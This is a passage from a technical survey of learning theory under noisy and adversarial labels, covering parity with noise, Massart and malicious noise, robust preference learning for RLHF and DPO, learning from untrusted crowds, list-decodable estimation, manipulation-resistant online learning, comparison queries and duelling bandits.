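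Solving the equations does not work with noise either, because errors build up when labels are added. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) shows that a sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s, where η is the noise rate. With n = 100, solving the equations typically means adding about 50 examples. At a noise rate of only 0.1, the result is correct 50.0007% of the time.

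There is no shortage of information. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all items, so the disputed-items bound shows that 362 examples with 10% noise are enough to single out the right one among 2^100 with 95% confidence. But the obvious way to find it is to try all 2^100. Blum and colleagues found a faster method, which uses many more examples so that it can add fewer of them at a time. With n = 100 it could run as follows:

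1. Draw about 5 million examples, cut each item into five blocks of 20 bits, and group the examples by their last block.
2. In each group, pick one example, add it to all the others, and discard it. Their last blocks are identical, so they cancel to zeros.
3. Do the same with the fourth, third and second blocks. Each remaining item is now a sum of 16 original examples and is zero outside the first block.
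4. Look for the item whose first bit is 1 and whose other bits are all 0, which turns up about 63% of the time. Its label shows whether the first bit is in the hidden subset.

At a noise rate of 0.1, this label is correct 51.4% of the time. A majority vote over about 17,000 successful runs is correct 99.9% of the time. The learner can find the other bits in the same way. Each bit takes about 10^11 examples, far fewer than the 10^30 candidates.

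With the best block sizes, the running time and the number of examples are both 2^O(n/log n) for any constant noise rate, which is slightly less than exponential. If the parity depends only on the first log n · log log n bits, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. No efficient statistical-query learner exists for that class, so statistical queries do not cover everything that is learnable with noise.

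Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn parity functions in general when labels are wrong at random (Reyzin, 2020, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*). Cryptographers have proposed encryption schemes based on variants of this problem. Random noise can therefore turn an easy learning problem into one that appears intractable, even though it barely changes how much data the learner needs.

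### Noise that varies from item to item

People find some items harder to label than others. Massart noise allows for this by giving each item x its own flip probability η(x), which can take any value up to a bound η_max below one half. Diochnos motivates this model with the example of human experts whose error rates depend on the item.

The measured disagreement of a hypothesis is now the average noise rate plus a penalty of 1 − 2η(x) for each item x it gets wrong, weighted by how often x occurs. Every penalty is positive, so the true rule still has the lowest measured disagreement. The disputed-items bound also holds, with η_max in place of η, because it only requires each label to be correct often enough. But the ranking of the other hypotheses may change. A hypothesis that errs on 10% of items, all free of noise, has a total penalty of 10 percentage points. Another that errs on 20% of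 items, all with η(x) = 0.4, has a total penalty of only 4 points, so its measured disagreement is lower even though its error is twice as high.

The bound has to hold for every item, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, both acceptable. The first makes up 10% of the data and gets the wrong label 60% of the time. The second makes up 90% and gets the wrong label 48% of the time. The true rule accepts both and disagrees with 49.2% of labels, so the average noise rate is below one half. But a rule that accepts only the second item disagrees with 47.2%, so the learner selects that rule however much data it has. More data also can't fix the labels when a convincing fake fools most raters, because their errors consistently favor the same wrong label.

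Even with the bound, learning efficiently is harder under Massart noise than under random classification noise. The standard test case is the halfspace, a rule that gives each feature a weight and accepts an item if the weighted total passes a threshold. Researchers had efficient algorithms for halfspaces with random classification noise by the late 1990s. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, by Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos, gave the first efficient algorithm for Massart noise that works for every distribution D in 2019. The algorithm's hypothesis disagrees with at most a fraction η_max + ε of the noisy labels.

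That guarantee is good if all items are about equally noisy, but weak if a few are much noisier than the rest. If 1% of all labels are wrong but a few items have a flip probability of 0.4, the true rule disagrees with 1% of labels, while the algorithm's guarantee only limits its error to about 40%. Later results suggest that efficient algorithms cannot do much better in general. In 2022, Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane, Pasin Manurangsi and Lisheng Ren assumed that a cryptographic problem called learning with errors is very hard, and proved that no polynomial-time learner can then guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η_max, even if the best halfspace has almost no error.

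Better guarantees need assumptions about the data. One is a margin, meaning that after scaling all items to length at most 1, none lies closer than γ to the boundary of the true halfspace. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, a 2025 paper by Gautam Chandrasekaran, Vasilis Kontonis and colleagues, gives a simple algorithm that reaches the same target, η_max + ε, with about 1/(ε²γ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. That matches the best efficient algorithms known for the milder random noise, so the variation in noise adds little to the number of examples needed here.

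Another option is to assume that the items follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. Efficient learners can then come within ε of the best halfspace, but they usually cannot be sure that the assumption holds. In 2023 Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that first tests the training data. Gaussian data pass with high probability, and the algorithm's guarantee holds for any data that pass, even if they are not Gaussian. If the data fail, the user knows there is no guarantee.

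### An opponent who chooses the items

Under malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985, an opponent takes over each example with probability η and may replace both the item and its label. The opponent knows the true rule and everything that has happened so far. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. This limit is 4.8% for a target error of 5%, and 0.99% for a target error of 1%. By contrast, learners can tolerate random classification noise at any rate below 50%.

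Diochnos gives a short proof that needs only two items, u and v, and two candidate rules. The rules agree on u and disagree on v, and v makes up a share ε of the data, so a learner with error below ε must get v right. Whenever the opponent takes over an example, it shows v with the wrong label. Correctly labeled copies of v then appear with probability (1 − η)ε and wrongly labeled ones with probability η. At η = ε/(1 + ε) these probabilities are equal, so the data look exactly the same whichever rule is true, and no amount of data helps the learner. If η is above this limit, the opponent can produce the same result by leaving some of the examples it takes over unchanged.

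The opponent has this power because it chooses the items. Under malicious classification noise, it can change only the label of whatever item comes up, though it can use all the earlier examples to decide whether to flip each label it controls. Diochnos shows that learning then needs no more data than under random classification noise. The disputed-items argument still applies, because the chance of a wrong label on any disputed item is at most η. But an opponent that picks the items can concentrate all its false examples on one rare item, so that they outnumber the correct labels there.

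This is a reason for people who collect feedback to assign items to raters at random. A dishonest rater who labels only assigned items does far less damage than a user who can submit any number of prompts on one obscure topic, although raters who coordinate their answers are a further problem. Carefully designed learning algorithms can get close to Kearns and Li's limit. Reyzin reports a theorem of Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur that any class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable under malicious noise at a rate proportional to ε, up to logarithmic factors.

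### Learning lower bounds after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some results on the difficulty of learning relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption from 1999 that was refuted in October 2026. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of setting yes-or-no variables so that a list of conditions all hold, where each condition needs at least one of up to three variables to have a stated value. The hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve 3SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that takes time 2^O(v log log v/√(log v)). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than v, but that is enough to refute the hypothesis.

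Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older, weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(v^(1−a)) for any constant a > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, and many lower bounds can be restated under it with a small loss in the exponent.

*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026), published three months before the refutation, shows how this works. It studies monotone formulas, which combine yes-or-no inputs using "and" and "or" but never "not". The formulas have size n on n inputs, and the labels are correct. The learner may output a much larger monotone circuit, which is like a formula except that it can reuse intermediate results. Assuming the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, the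 paper proves that PAC learning takes time n^Ω(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial.

Their proof converts a 3SAT problem with v variables into a source of labelled examples, described by about M = 2^O(√v) symbols. If the 3SAT problem has a solution, a small monotone formula fits every example. If it has none, no monotone circuit, even a fairly large one, predicts the labels much better than a coin toss. A fast learner could therefore be used to decide whether the 3SAT problem has a solution. Since log M is of order √v, a learner running in time M^(o(log M)) would solve 3SAT in time 2^o(v), which the old hypothesis ruled out.

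The conversion is still valid, but a 3SAT algorithm that fast would not contradict the weaker randomised Satisfiability Hypothesis, so the calculation has to start from a somewhat faster learner. If a learner ran in time M^((log M)^(1−a)) for some constant a > 0, the resulting algorithm would solve 3SAT in time 2^O(v^(1−a/2)), which the hypothesis rules out. So learning monotone formulas of size n still takes more than n^((log n)^(1−a)) time for every a > 0. This bound appears in neither paper, but it follows from the size of Cavalar and colleagues' conversion, and Brunner and colleagues explicitly allow conversions that take this long. It is slightly lower than the old bound but still exceeds every polynomial.

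The refutation does not make monotone formulas faster to learn, because the proof turns learners into 3SAT algorithms and not the reverse. It also does not affect the other hardness results described here. Kearns's lower bound for parity functions uses no such hypothesis, the one for Massart halfspaces uses a cryptographic assumption, and Pitt and Valiant's result on three-checklist rules uses a much weaker assumption about NP. Blum and colleagues' algorithm for parity with noise was already subexponential, and its exponent, n/log n, is smaller than that of the new 3SAT algorithms.

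### Flipped labels in preference data

In RLHF a label records which of two answers a person preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model people almost never choose the much worse of two answers, but raters who misread the instructions or click the wrong button can do so at any time. Suppose that each recorded choice is flipped with probability η, whatever the pair. If p is the true probability that a person prefers A to B, the data show

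η + (1 − 2η)p.

This is the same identity as before. It preserves the order within any single pair, so if most people prefer A, most recorded choices still favour A.

The reward gap does shrink. At η = 0.2, a true gap of 3 means that people prefer A 95% of the time, but only 77% of the labels favor A, so a reward model fitted in the usual way estimates a gap of 1.22. A true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57. The fitted gap cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, however large the true gap is. Large gaps therefore shrink proportionally more than small ones, which affects the trained policy because the policy weights each answer by e^(r/τ).

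Uneven shrinking can even reverse the ranking of two answers that are compared only through other answers. Suppose answer A's true reward is 3 above C's, B's is 1.4 above D's, and D's is 1.4 above C's, so A is better than B by 0.2. Raters compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. With 20% of choices flipped, the fitted gap between A and C is 1.22, while each gap of 1.4 becomes 0.76, which puts B 1.52 above C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, and more comparisons of the same pairs will not correct it. Angluin and Laird's guarantee for a learner that counts disagreements does not extend to one that maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

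If developers know η, they can correct for it. Let L be the usual loss on a comparison, −ln σ(reward gap), with the recorded winner as the preferred answer, and let L′ be the loss with the two answers swapped. The corrected loss is

((1 − η)L − ηL′) / (1 − 2η).

Averaging over the random flips cancels the terms for the wrong order and leaves exactly the loss on the correct label. *Provably Robust DPO*, a 2024 paper by Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan, applied this correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Since the best policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/τ), the reward gap between two answers equals τ times the difference between their values of ln(π/π_ref). Developers can put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

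For policies with d parameters and n comparisons, the paper proves that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2η), under assumptions that include good data coverage. Keeping this bound fixed as noise increases takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons as with noiseless labels, which is 2.8 times as many at η = 0.2 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4. The same factor appears in Angluin and Laird's bound. In experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, the corrected method was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO.

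The correction has a practical drawback when each pair appears only once. The ordinary loss pushes the recorded winner's reward up less as the reward gap grows, but the corrected loss never stops pushing, so a large model can keep increasing the gap on a mislabelled pair. Directly fitting the probability of the recorded choice, allowing for flips, as η + (1 − 2η)σ(reward gap) avoids this, because it treats a choice that strongly contradicts the other data as a probable labelling error.

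Both approaches need a value for η, which is hard to estimate from ordinary comparisons. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, the two answers may be nearly equal in quality, or one may be clearly better and some raters careless. Developers can mix in pairs where one answer is plainly better, such as a correct sum next to a wrong one, and measure how often raters choose the worse answer. This rate estimates the part of η caused by inattention. It will be too low for the rest of the data if raters also make mistakes because the material is difficult, and the noise will then vary from pair to pair, as it does under Massart noise.

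## Raters who may be dishonest

A company that hires thousands of raters online cannot vet them all. Some may click at random, and others may collude to promote a product. Theorists model such a crowd by assuming that a fraction α of the raters is reliable and nothing about the rest, who may know the learning algorithm and coordinate their answers. The learner is not told which raters are reliable. What it can learn depends on whether α is above or below one half, and on whether it has access to a trusted person.

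### When most raters are reliable

In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) assumed that reliable raters always label according to the true rule. The learner draws the items at random and picks the raters, which rules out malicious noise.

Suppose that 70% of raters are perfect. The obvious method is to ask several random raters about each item and take the majority answer. By a standard tail bound, the learner needs 114 votes per item to be 95% sure that every label is right for 1,000 items, and 193 votes per item for a million. If only 55% of raters are perfect, 1,000 items need 1,971 votes each. With fewer votes per item, some labels would be wrong, and the errors might all fall on one kind of item, which few efficient learning algorithms can tolerate. Asking the same few raters about every item would not work for large datasets, because nobody can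 label a million items.

Awasthi and colleagues reduce the cost by alternating between labelling and learning. They use a 1990 result by Robert Schapire on boosting, which combines several rough rules into an accurate one:

1. Draw a small sample, label it by full majority votes, and fit a rule h₁.
2. Screen a large sample for mistakes by h₁. For each item, ask one random rater at a time, and discard the item as soon as most of the answers so far agree with h₁. Keep the item if this never happens within a set number of answers.
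3. Label the kept items and a small random sample by full votes. Fit a rule h₂ to a mixture of these items in which h₁ is wrong half the time.
4. Take a small sample of items on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, label it by full votes, and fit a rule h₃.
5. Classify new items by the majority of h₁, h₂ and h₃.

If each rule has error p on the kind of items it was trained for, the combined rule has error at most 3p² − 2p³. For example, if each of the three rules has 0.5% error, the combined rule has less than 0.0075% error.

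Screening takes few answers because h₁ is usually right. When h₁ is right about an item, each answer agrees with it with probability at least 0.7, and the learner can discard the item after 2.5 answers on average. When h₁ is wrong, the learner keeps the item with probability at least 4/7, so it finds most of the mistakes.

For a class of a million rules, the finite-class bound gives about 168,000 examples for an error of 0.01%, but only about 3,400 for an error of 0.5%. Full votes on all 168,000 examples would take about 29 million labels, while the alternating method would take about 4 million by a rough count. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the number of labels per example stays below a constant as the target error shrinks, and that no rater has to label more than one item.

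### Checks by a trusted expert

If fewer than half of the raters are perfect, a majority vote can be wrong on every item. For this case, Awasthi and colleagues let the learner ask a trusted expert about a few items and use each answer to remove bad raters.

Suppose that 20% of raters are perfect. Any answer given by more than 80% of the raters must be right, because at least one perfect rater gave it. The learner looks for an item on which at most 90% of the raters agree, asks the expert about it, and drops every rater who got it wrong. This removes at least 10% of the pool, whichever side was right, and never removes a perfect rater. A single check removes all the dishonest raters if they all lie on that item, and if only a few lie at a time, the majority is still right.

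In general, the learner needs at most 2/α checks, which is 10 in this example. After that, either perfect raters make up most of the pool or the remaining raters agree on nearly every item, and the learner can use the alternating method. The number of checks does not depend on how many items the learner needs. Each new rater must answer the earlier test items before labelling anything else, so the load per rater and the number of labels per example both grow in proportion to 1/α.

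Even good raters make mistakes, and this procedure would drop one after a single mistake on a test item. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) allows reliable raters to make occasional mistakes, as under Massart noise. The number of expert checks is still constant if each reliable rater's chance of error on any item is below α/16. This condition is strict, since with α = 0.2 the chance of error must be below 1.25%.

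If no rater is perfect and there is no expert, all the raters may follow the same slightly wrong rule, and the learner cannot detect this. But the learner may still be able to identify the better raters. Suppose more than half of the raters have error at most 5% and the rest have error at least 20%. Two good raters disagree on at most 10% of items, while a good and a bad rater disagree on at least 15%. The learner can compare random pairs of raters and link those who disagree on less than 12.5% of a shared sample. With a few further comparisons, the good raters form the largest linked group, even if the bad raters agree perfectly with one another, because the good raters are in the majority.

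A related task is to pick out the good items from a fixed collection, such as essays that students grade for one another. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that when a fraction α of the raters is reliable, a manager who also rates some items can find almost all the high-quality ones, and at most a fraction ε of the items selected will be low-quality. If a fraction β of the items is high-quality, each rater gives about 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings and the manager about 1/(βε²), up to logarithmic factors. Neither number grows with the size of the collection. Halving α multiplies the number of ratings each rater must give by eight but doesn't change the number the manager must give.

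### A short list instead of one answer

Often the learner receives a finished dataset and cannot ask further questions. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied this case in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). They assumed that a fraction α of the data points are independent draws from the distribution of interest and that the rest can be anything.

When α is one half or less, the learner may be unable to give a single reliable answer. For example, suppose 400 raters each check a random sample of a chatbot's replies and report the percentage that contain errors. One quarter of the raters are honest. The reports form four groups of 100, centred on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and each group has the spread that honest sampling would produce.

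Any of the four groups could be the honest one, and the data would look the same in each case. The learner therefore gives any particular answer with the same probability in each case, even if it randomises. No answer is close to two of the four values, so the learner's chances of success in the four cases add up to at most 1, and in at least one case it succeeds no more than 25% of the time. Collecting more reports does not help if all four groups grow at the same rate.

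However, a list of the four values always contains a good answer. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can produce a short list with at least one accurate answer. The list can be short because a false answer needs about as much support in the data as the true one. With α = 1/4, there is room for only three false answers with that much support.

The groups are easy to see when each report is a single number but much harder to find when each has thousands of coordinates. If honest points have standard deviation σ in every direction, a typical one in 10,000 dimensions lies about 100σ from their mean. Charikar and colleagues nevertheless give an efficient algorithm that outputs about 1/α candidate means, one of which is within a constant times σ√(ln(2/α)/α) of the true mean. For α = 1/4, this distance is a constant times 2.9σ in any number of dimensions.

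The algorithm fits a separate estimate to each data point but confines all the estimates to one small ellipsoid. False points can affect the estimates for honest points only by changing the shape of the ellipsoid. If they change it much, the algorithm removes them as outliers. It then groups the remaining estimates into clusters and outputs one candidate per cluster. The paper's general error bound is much less useful for some other problems, and for a standard example of linear classification it is too weak to guarantee anything.

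### Choosing from the list

A small amount of verified data can pick out the right candidate from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and note that about log m verified points should be enough to choose among m candidates, for the same reason as in the finite-class bound. Suppose the right candidate fits every verified point and each wrong one fits a random verified point at most half the time. With four candidates and six verified points, the chance that any wrong candidate fits all six is at most 3/64, or 4.7%. With 100 candidates, 11 points give about the same confidence.

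The chosen answer can only be as accurate as the best entry on the list. For Gaussian data with σ = 1, any method whose list length is polynomial in 1/α must have an error of at least order √(ln(1/α)). Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could do better. They proved that a list of length

L = exp(O(ln²(1/α)/ε²))

can contain an entry within ε of the true mean, and that no method can do with a much shorter list. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows very fast with accuracy, because halving ε multiplies the exponent by four.

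Choosing from such a long list is still feasible, because it takes only on the order of ln(L)/ε² verified points. With α = 1/4, ε = 0.1 and constant factors left out, that is about 19,000 points in any number of dimensions. Estimating the mean from verified points alone would take about 100 per dimension, or a million in 10,000 dimensions. The untrusted data can therefore greatly reduce the checking needed, even though three quarters of them may be false.

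This result is mainly theoretical so far. It covers only Gaussian data with a known spread, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of dimensions only if α and ε are fixed. Even then, the polynomial's degree grows with ln L.

### Learning online from untrusted users

A service that learns from its users can also use each user's own history. Christiano (2016) used this history in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* to protect honest users when most of the others are adversarial.

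There are N users and M experts, where an expert is any fixed source of recommendations. In each round one user makes a decision, and the algorithm chooses which expert to follow. The user then learns the loss, between −1 and 1, that they would have had from following each expert, and reports these losses to the algorithm. Dishonest users can report anything. The algorithm's regret is the honest users' total loss minus the total loss they would have had if they had all followed the single expert that was best for them as a group.

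The table compares three situations for 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are honest, with a million experts and 1,000 decisions per user. The formulas leave out constant factors and use k for the number of decisions per user, |H| for the number of honest users and α for the honest users' share of all users.

| Situation | Regret per honest user | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Each user learns alone | √(k ln M) | 118 |
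| Honest users know one another and pool their reports | √(k ln M / \|H\|) | 4 |
| Nobody knows who is honest, and α is below one half | √(k (ln M / \|H\| + ln(1/α))) | 48 |

Honest users do better than they would alone, even if 90% of the reports are lies. The extra term ln(1/α) arises because users don't know whom to trust. If the users form 1/α separate groups, each user has to learn from experience which group's advice works for them, and Christiano notes that no algorithm can avoid this. A user's own results thus serve the same purpose as verified data in the semi-verified model.

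One way to get such a guarantee is to make a copy of every expert for every possible set of users, and to let each copy advise only the users in its set. One copy of each expert then advises exactly the honest users. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts, so the amount of data needed is reasonable. But with 10,000 users there are 2^10,000 possible sets, far too many to compute with.

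Christiano's algorithm instead learns, for each expert, which users it should advise. It gives every expert an overall weight and, for every user, a probability of being active. Each round then works as follows:

1. The algorithm looks up how likely each expert is to be active for the current user.
2. It follows an expert chosen at random, in proportion to overall weight times this probability.
3. Once the user reports the losses, experts that did better than the algorithm's average gain weight and those that did worse lose it, in proportion to how active they were.
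4. If an expert did better than average for this user, the algorithm makes it more likely to be active for the same user in future. If it did worse, the algorithm makes it less likely.

Suppose manipulators report terrible results for the expert that is best for honest users. The expert loses some weight, but it also becomes inactive for those accounts, so further lies from them do little damage. In the proof, if honest users did much worse than their best expert, that expert would gain a lot of weight by being active only for them. Step 4 finds a set of users that gives it nearly as much weight. But no expert's share of the total weight can exceed 1, so the honest users' regret cannot grow large.

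The proof does not rely on a definition of honesty, and the guarantee holds for every group of users at once, so it also covers sincere users with different tastes.

Christiano's doctoral thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), extended this work. The damage malicious users can do depends on how many of them there are, not on how much data each one submits. Someone who can open unlimited accounts can still do great harm, and Christiano suggests entry fees as a possible remedy. The bounds improve if the service knows who is connected to whom, for example through a social network, and honest users have few dishonest friends. In that case, the bounds can be useful even if each user makes only one decision.

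The guarantee weakens when users report only on the option they received. Christiano proved that pooling then helps very little if there are many options. In the proof, a coin toss decides whether each option is good or bad for each user. When each user has made half as many decisions as there are options, there is some option that at least half of the users have never tried, and it would have been good for many of them. The users it would have been good for form a group that could have avoided all losses by always choosing it, but the algorithm had no data that could identify them. Chatbot users who rate only the reply they see give this weaker kind of feedback.

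Pooling works better if there are only two options, such as whether to buy from a certain merchant. For such decisions, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives a method that approaches the best possible behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user, even if a large majority of users are malicious.

Christiano and Steinhardt both went on to research AI alignment, Christiano at OpenAI. Christiano's thesis begins with the problem that feedback from millions of untrusted users helps define the objectives of learning systems. That is also a fair description of RLHF, although the thesis takes its examples from services such as online marketplaces. Charikar and colleagues hoped their guarantees would help people design learning systems that stay secure when an attacker controls part of the training data.

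### When the trusted people are wrong

In the results on labels, a reliable rater is one who knows the right answer, so an honest rater who is mistaken counts as unreliable. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg. An expert check can correct this mistake, because the raters who know better disagree with the others, and the disagreement prompts the learner to consult the expert. If a false proof convinces every rater, no one disagrees and the learner never consults the expert.

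The expert's own mistakes are worse. If the expert gets one test item wrong, Awasthi and colleagues' procedure drops every perfect rater and keeps only those who made the same mistake. In the semi-verified model, a checker who approves bad data may select the wrong entry from the list. Christiano's guarantee also depends on what honest users report. If a chatbot's wrong medical advice satisfies all of them, they will report a low loss, and the algorithm can keep giving that advice with almost no measured regret.

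## Comparisons and written comments in place of scores

People do not compare two items by scoring each one first, as Shah, Parekh and colleagues found in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). Asking for scores is therefore not necessarily better than asking for comparisons, even though a score out of 100 can take a hundred values, a comparison has only two possible results, and two scores also show which item was rated higher. Shah and colleagues set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned people to enter numbers or compare pairs, then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted how many were wrong.

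Comparing items directly was faster and more accurate than estimating a number for each in all five tasks that had a right answer. People who estimated the areas of circles got the order wrong 18% of the time, against 6% for people who compared the circles. For distances between cities, the error rates were 46% and 17%. The gain in accuracy was small in some tasks, such as counting spelling mistakes (46% against 40%).

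A comparison gives at most one bit of information, so comparisons may not produce a better final estimate than scores even if they have less error per answer. Shah and colleagues proved that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whether the n answers are comparisons or scores, so comparisons give a better estimate only if they are accurate enough. They suggest first trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

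Comparisons also leave out how much each prompt matters. Suppose one chatbot gives better medical advice and another writes better poems. Two users may agree on which advice and which poem is better but still want different chatbots, because one of them cares more about medicine. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only comparisons must choose the same chatbot for both users, which is the wrong choice for one of them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses this argument to prove that no method can always pick the better of two policies from comparisons of responses to the same prompt.

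### Comparisons that save labels

Comparisons can be much more useful when the learner chooses them. Suppose the learner has a large pool of unlabelled items and wants to find all their labels with as few questions as possible. If the items lie on a line and the true rule is a threshold, binary search needs at most 22 labels for a million items. Binary search no longer works in the plane, where the rule is a straight line with positive items on one side. If the items lie on a circle, a line can separate any one item from the rest, so a learner that has seen only positive labels must still check every remaining item.

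Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, let the learner ask a second kind of question. In their example, a label tells the learner whether a person liked a film, and a comparison tells it which of two films the person liked more. Formally, each item x has a hidden score f(x), which is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other, and a comparison reveals which of two items has the higher score. Their algorithm for the plane works as follows:

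1. Draw 30 unlabelled items at random and ask for their labels.
2. Use comparisons to find q, the positive item with the lowest score.
3. Stretch an imaginary rubber band around the positive items, and let p and r be the neighbours of q on it. Label everything in the cone that starts at q and opens towards p and r as positive.
4. Do the same for the negative items, with the signs reversed, and repeat with the items that still have no label.

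The cone contains no mistakes. Every point in it can be written as q + s(p − q) + t(r − q), with s and t at least zero. The score f is linear apart from a constant, so the point's score is f(q) + s(f(p) − f(q)) + t(f(r) − f(q)). Because q has the lowest score of the three, neither bracket is negative, so the sum is positive. In the circle example, the cone covers everything except the two arcs between q and its neighbours, which on average make up about a tenth of the circle.

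Each round takes at most 60 questions and, with probability at least one half, labels at least half of the remaining items. Labelling a million items therefore takes at most about 40 rounds on average, or 2,400 questions. A learner that only needs to reach error ε can collect the usual number of unlabelled items, of order 1/ε, and label them this way. The number of questions then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

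The saving depends on how many labels can be inferred from other answers. The inference dimension of a class is the smallest k such that, in any set of k items, at least one item's label can be inferred from the labels and comparisons of the others. It is 3 for thresholds on a line and 5 for half-planes. Suppose a learner of half-planes knows all the labels and comparisons for 30 random items and then draws a 31st. At least one of the 31 labels can be inferred from the other items. If that item is removed, the same is true of the remaining 30, and so on until only 4 are left. At least 27 of the 31 labels can therefore be inferred from the other items. The new item is equally likely to be any of the 31, so the learner can infer its label with probability at least 27/31, or about 87%.

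Kane and colleagues proved that a class with inference dimension k needs at most order k log k log n questions for n items. If the inference dimension is infinite, as it is for halfspaces in three or more dimensions, the worst case takes order 1/ε questions to reach error ε, even with comparisons. For these halfspaces, the items can be placed so that every comparison has the same result whichever single item the plane cuts off, so comparisons don't help identify that item.

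Such arrangements require either very precise coordinates or items extremely close to the boundary. If neither is possible, the number of questions is again logarithmic in n, though it grows with the number of dimensions. For the 2^N possible strings of N yes-or-no features, on the order of N² questions are enough, up to logarithmic factors, whereas labels alone could require asking about all 2^N strings. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that a well-behaved distribution of items also avoids the problem. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends the approach to answers that are sometimes wrong.

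### Duelling bandits

A developer may want to find the best of several options, such as versions of a chatbot, while people are using them. In the duelling bandits problem, which Yisong Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009, the learner picks two options in each round and sees which one a user prefers. Option i beats option j with a fixed probability that the learner does not know. The usual target is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time.

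*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) gives the standard definition of regret. An option's gap is the probability that the Condorcet winner beats it, minus one half, and the regret of a round is the average gap of the two options chosen. If the winner beats A 60% of the time and B 70% of the time, a duel between A and B has a regret of (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. Only a duel between the winner and itself has zero regret, and it provides no information, so the learner has to experiment less and less.

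A rough calculation shows how much experimenting is needed. An option with a gap of 0.1 wins at least half of m duels against the Condorcet winner with probability at most e^(−0.02m). This bound falls below 1 in 10,000 after 461 duels, each of which adds 0.05 to the regret, for a total of 23. Over a million rounds, the failure probability should be 1 in a million, which takes 691 duels and adds about 35. Regret therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds T, and with K options the best algorithms have regret of order K log T.

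The RUCB algorithm assumes only that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more often than not. It calculates the highest win probability consistent with the data for each pair, then tests an option that could still be the winner. A Condorcet winner may not exist, but according to *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026), most work on duelling bandits still assumes that one does.

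### When preferences run in a cycle

Suppose one user ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each user is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every answer loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed a target that always exists. They let P(a, b) be the probability that a beats b minus the probability that b beats a. A von Neumann winner is a way of choosing options at random, with probability w(a) for option a, such that

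Σₐ w(a) P(a, b) ≥ 0 for every option b.

A random choice of this kind wins at least half the time against any single option. In rock-paper-scissors, the values of P are:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing each row with probability 1/3 gives an average of zero in every column, so this mixture ties with every option. If scissors beat paper only 60% of the time, the two entries for that pair become 0.2 and −0.2. The von Neumann winner then plays rock with probability 1/11 and paper and scissors with probability 5/11 each. Rock becomes rarer because paper, which beats it, now loses to scissors less often.

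A von Neumann winner always exists because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose two players each choose an option and the preferred option wins. A player who knows the opponent's mixture can at least tie by copying it. By the theorem, a player who may randomise can guarantee the same result without knowing the opponent's mixture. So some mixture at least ties with every option and every other mixture, which makes it a von Neumann winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, this mixture always chooses it.

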